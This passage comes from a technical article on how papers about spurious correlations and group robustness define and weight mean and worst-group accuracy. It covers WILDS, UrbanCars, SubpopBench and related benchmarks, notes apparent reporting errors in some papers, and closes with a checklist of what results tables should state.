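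LV-Group is their extension of group DRO. It minimises a weighted sum of the highest group loss and the highest loss on any single input within a set of typical inputs, so it also guards against changes that the groups do not capture. It beats their group DRO by about 6 points on both the mean and the minimum. They also report the gap between the mean and the minimum as a measure of fairness, but it is almost the same for both methods (31.2 and 31.4 points), so the gap alone does not show the improvement.

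Another small difference can arise when results are averaged over several runs. Koh and colleagues report 56.0% as ERM's worst-group accuracy, below the 57.4% they give for toxic comments about other religions. This is probably because the worst group varied between their five runs and they took the minimum in each run before averaging. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs before taking the minimum can never give a lower figure and often gives a higher one.

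### The other WILDS datasets

Most of the other WILDS datasets do not use a worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose each dataset's main metric with experts in the relevant field.

| Dataset | Task | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst of 5 regions |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
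| Amazon | Star ratings from reviews | 10th percentile of the users' accuracies |
| Py150 | Code completion | Accuracy on class and method names |
| iWildCam | Species in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 over 182 species |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field photographs | Mean over photography sessions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules | Mean of average precision over 128 tests |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue scans | Accuracy at an unseen hospital |
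| RxRx1 | Genetic treatments of cells | Accuracy on unseen experimental batches |

**FMoW** groups images by region alone, so the proportions of the 62 kinds of land use differ between regions. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. ERM's mean accuracy on the test images was 53.0%, with 32.3% in Africa and between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions.

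Africa was the worst region only on the later images. On held-out images from the training years, the same models scored 69.1% there and did worst in Europe, at about 58%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels causes part of the drop in Africa, since African images contain far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. The drop shrinks when training includes later images. When half of the training images came from 2013 onwards, in a training set no larger than before, worst-region accuracy on the later test images was 48.6%.

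Group DRO scored 30.8% on the worst region, slightly below ERM. This is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because its training groups were years, while the metric is the lowest accuracy in any region.

**Amazon** is scored by the 10th percentile of user accuracy, the level that about nine in ten users reach or exceed. The dataset has thousands of users, so the lowest user accuracy would mostly reflect one unlucky or unusual person. The WILDS website describes the goal as high performance in the tail as well as a high average. Unlike a minimum, the 10th percentile doesn't guarantee a level of accuracy for every user, so a model could get every review wrong for the worst-served 5% without lowering it.

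**PovertyMap** is scored by correlation, so its lowest group score need not relate to the overall score as it would with accuracy. The overall correlation is not a weighted average of the correlations within groups. If cities are richer than the countryside, a model that only tells the two apart can have a high correlation overall but zero correlation within each.

**Py150** measures accuracy on class and method names instead of taking the minimum over groups, because earlier studies had found that code completion models do badly on method names, among other things. Choosing the weak group in advance avoids the downward bias of picking the lowest of several noisy measurements, but it would miss a different group that turned out to be worse.

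**iWildCam** uses macro F1, which averages F1 scores over labels and gives every species the same weight. The F1 score of a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Rare animals matter most to the ecologists who use such models, but a model that never recognises one of the 182 species can lose at most about half a percentage point.

**GlobalWheat** also uses an equal-weight mean. Koh and colleagues list ERM's accuracy in each of 21 photography sessions, for half of the official test images, so other weights can be tried. The equal-weight mean is 49.6%, with a session of seven images counting as much as one of 100. Weighting every image equally gives 47.9%. Accuracy ranges from 16.0% in one session to 77.1% in another, which neither mean shows.

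### UrbanCars

The task in UrbanCars is to classify the car in a photograph as urban or country. In the training data, both the background and a second object tend to match the label. Label, background and object together define eight groups. Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced the dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the paper mentioned above in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. They weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data and call the resulting mean "in-distribution accuracy".

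*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* lists scores for several methods, including its own, ULE, which trains one network to avoid the features that a second network relies on. The last column below is the highest possible equal-weight mean over eight groups for the given worst-group accuracy, which assumes the other seven groups have 100% accuracy.

| | "Average accuracy" | Worst group | Highest possible equal-weight mean |
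|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 28.4% | 91.1% |
| JTT | 95.9% | 55.8% | 94.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| ULE | 98.2% | 71.6% | 96.5% |

The means for ERM, JTT and ULE are too high to be equal-weight means, although the paper's only formula for average accuracy weights all groups equally. The paper gives that formula when describing Waterbirds, and says that it follows the protocol of Li and colleagues for UrbanCars. The column is therefore sound, but readers would misinterpret it if they applied the formula to it.

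ERM's mean and worst-group accuracies also limit how much weight its worst group can have in the mean. The mean accuracy is 97.6%, so the mean error is 2.4%. The worst group's error is 71.6%, so its weight can be at most 2.4/71.6, or 3.4%. With equal group weights, it would be 12.5%.

### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues report the lowest group accuracy on 10 of their 12 datasets. The other two, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no attribute labels, so the paper reports the lowest class accuracy instead. The number and definition of groups vary by dataset. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each. CheXpert has 12, which combine the label with race and gender. NICO++ has up to 360, one for each pairing of object and context.

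On NICO++, two methods have a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% in all three runs. Most test groups have 50 images, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 33.3%, so the worst group must be a smaller one, perhaps with only a few images.

A training-weighted mean would give some NICO++ groups zero weight. When an object-context pairing had fewer than 75 images, Yang and colleagues left it out of the training set and kept its images for validation and testing, to see how models handle familiar objects in contexts where they have never seen them.

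The benchmark summarises each method by its average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, and this average also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Without attribute labels, deep feature reweighting has the highest average, 66.2%, followed by CRT, which retrains only the classifier with balanced classes, at 66.1%. The lead comes from Waterbirds, where deep feature reweighting is 12.7 points ahead. CRT is ahead by about a point on average over the other 11 datasets.

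### The same names for different means

*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) uses heat maps of the regions a classifier relies on to find groups where it does badly. It reports an "adjusted average accuracy", which weights each group's test accuracy by the group's training share, on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. SubpopBench and Pan and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" to mean accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is the equal-weight mean.

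Marani and colleagues correct for group sizes by restoring the imbalance of the training data, while Yang and colleagues do so by removing all imbalance. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each definition to the invented Model A.

| Name | Used by | What counts equally or sets the weights | Model A on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Sagawa and colleagues | Training shares | 96.8% |
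| Average accuracy | Yang and colleagues | Every test example | 85.4% |
| Average test accuracy | *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* | Every group | 83.5% |
| Adjusted average accuracy | Marani and colleagues | Training shares | 96.8% |
| Adjusted accuracy | Yang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues | Every group | 83.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* | Every group | 83.5% |
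| Balanced accuracy | Yang and colleagues | Every class | 83.5% |

Group-balanced accuracy, which weights every group equally, and class-balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, agree on Waterbirds only because its test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. They differ on the CelebA test set, where the blond class has 180 men and 2,480 women. Blond men get 25% of the weight in group-balanced accuracy but 3.4% (half of 180/2,660) in class-balanced accuracy.

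Mean accuracy can never be lower than worst-group accuracy, but *ViG-Bias* reports a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% and an average of 75.0% for one method on the NICO++ version with the strongest correlation. The two numbers may have been swapped, or one of them may be wrong. The table also gives the gap as a positive 2.1 points, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

### Means copied from earlier papers

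The Waterbirds table in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* combines the paper's own results with figures copied from the literature, and gives no weights for the copied rows. The ERM row is Sagawa and colleagues' training-weighted result, while the paper's own rows presumably use its equal-weight formula.

With a ResNet-50, ULE has a mean accuracy of 89.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%. The table also lists SSA, a method that guesses missing group labels, at 92.2% and 89.0%. SSA's lead of 2.6 points on the mean could come from higher accuracy on the other groups or from different group weights.

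The published numbers are enough to answer it. Let a_min be the lowest group accuracy, M the equal-weight mean over m groups, and w_max the largest weight in some other mean. All the groups together are m(M − a_min) above the minimum, so

other mean ≤ a_min + w_max × m × (M − a_min)

For ULE on Waterbirds, where landbirds on land have 73% of the training weight, the bound is 89.0 + 0.73 × 4 × 0.6, or 90.8%. SSA's mean would still be higher if it is training-weighted, but perhaps by only 1.4 points. For a model with a weak group, such as one trained with ERM, the bound would be far too loose to be useful.

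The same table also seems to contain a simpler copying error. Its row for group DRO lists a mean accuracy of 97.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, but in the results of Sagawa and colleagues, the model with 86.0% stopped training early and had a mean of 93.2%. The row seems to combine figures from two models, which makes group DRO look better than either model did. On CelebA, the paper's row for group DRO does match a single early-stopped model.

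### Benchmarks disagree about the best method

Two benchmarks can rank methods very differently even when they define worst-group accuracy the same way. These worst-group accuracies are from Yang and colleagues, for models trained and validated without attribute labels. Class resampling draws examples of rare labels more often. LfF trains one model to rely heavily on the shortcut and a second to focus on the examples the first gets wrong.

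| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 41.7% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 13.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 75.8% |

Class resampling is the best method on CelebA but almost the worst on Waterbirds. LfF beats ERM by 6 points on Waterbirds but trails it by 28 points on CheXpert. Deep feature reweighting leads on Waterbirds by more than 11 points but does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

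A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the methods. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Across the 16 methods with distinct results, it is 0.83 between CelebA and CheXpert, 0.27 between CelebA and Waterbirds, and −0.25 between Waterbirds and MultiNLI. With so few methods, chance alone often produces values of about 0.25 in either direction, so only the agreement between CelebA and CheXpert is clear.

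That agreement makes sense, because blond hair is rare in CelebA, one of the two labels is rare in CheXpert, and methods that balance the classes do well on both. The problem in Waterbirds is instead a strong link between attribute and label. Yang and colleagues measure this link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and below 0.001 for CheXpert. The measure doesn't account for how easily a model can detect the attribute, so it is only a rough guide to how likely a model is to use the shortcut.

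Bell and colleagues also found that the best methods on one benchmark can do badly on another, and they propose three tests of whether a benchmark is valid. First, ordinary training should fail on the benchmark because of the spurious correlation; their statistic K measures this failure. Second, the benchmark's scores should separate good methods from bad ones. Third, its ranking of methods should agree with those of other benchmarks that pass. They conclude that some popular benchmarks don't meaningfully measure how well a method handles spurious correlations, and they advise practitioners to choose a method based on its results on the benchmark most like their own problem.

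Two sound benchmarks can disagree because they measure different problems, so the last test needs some care. CheXpert would be a poor benchmark for checking whether a method removes a shortcut, but a reasonable one for someone whose actual problem is a rare disease. An average over many benchmarks hides this distinction, so the advice to look for the one most similar to the problem at hand seems right.

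### Tests of language models

The same choices arise when testing a language model on several subjects. Suppose a test has 1,500 questions on law and 100 on each of 15 other subjects, and a model answers 60% of the law questions and 90% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 75% if every question counts equally and 88% if every subject counts equally, but neither average shows that law is the weak subject.

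Group weights often matter less when the groups are languages. If a test consists of the same questions translated into every language, the mean over all questions equals the average of the per-language accuracies. The lowest language accuracy still has to be reported separately, because a model can do very badly in one of 20 languages and lose less than 5 points on the mean.

### What a results table must state

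A reader can interpret a table of means and worst-group accuracies, and reuse its numbers, if the table or its caption gives:

- the labels and attributes that define the groups, how many groups there are, and whether they overlap or leave examples out
- the number of test examples in each group
- the weights in the mean, and the dataset they come from
- the accuracy of every group, or of the lowest few if there are hundreds
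- the number of training runs, what the ± sign stands for, and whether the minimum comes before or after averaging over runs
- the validation metric that chose the model
- the source of every copied row, and the weights used there
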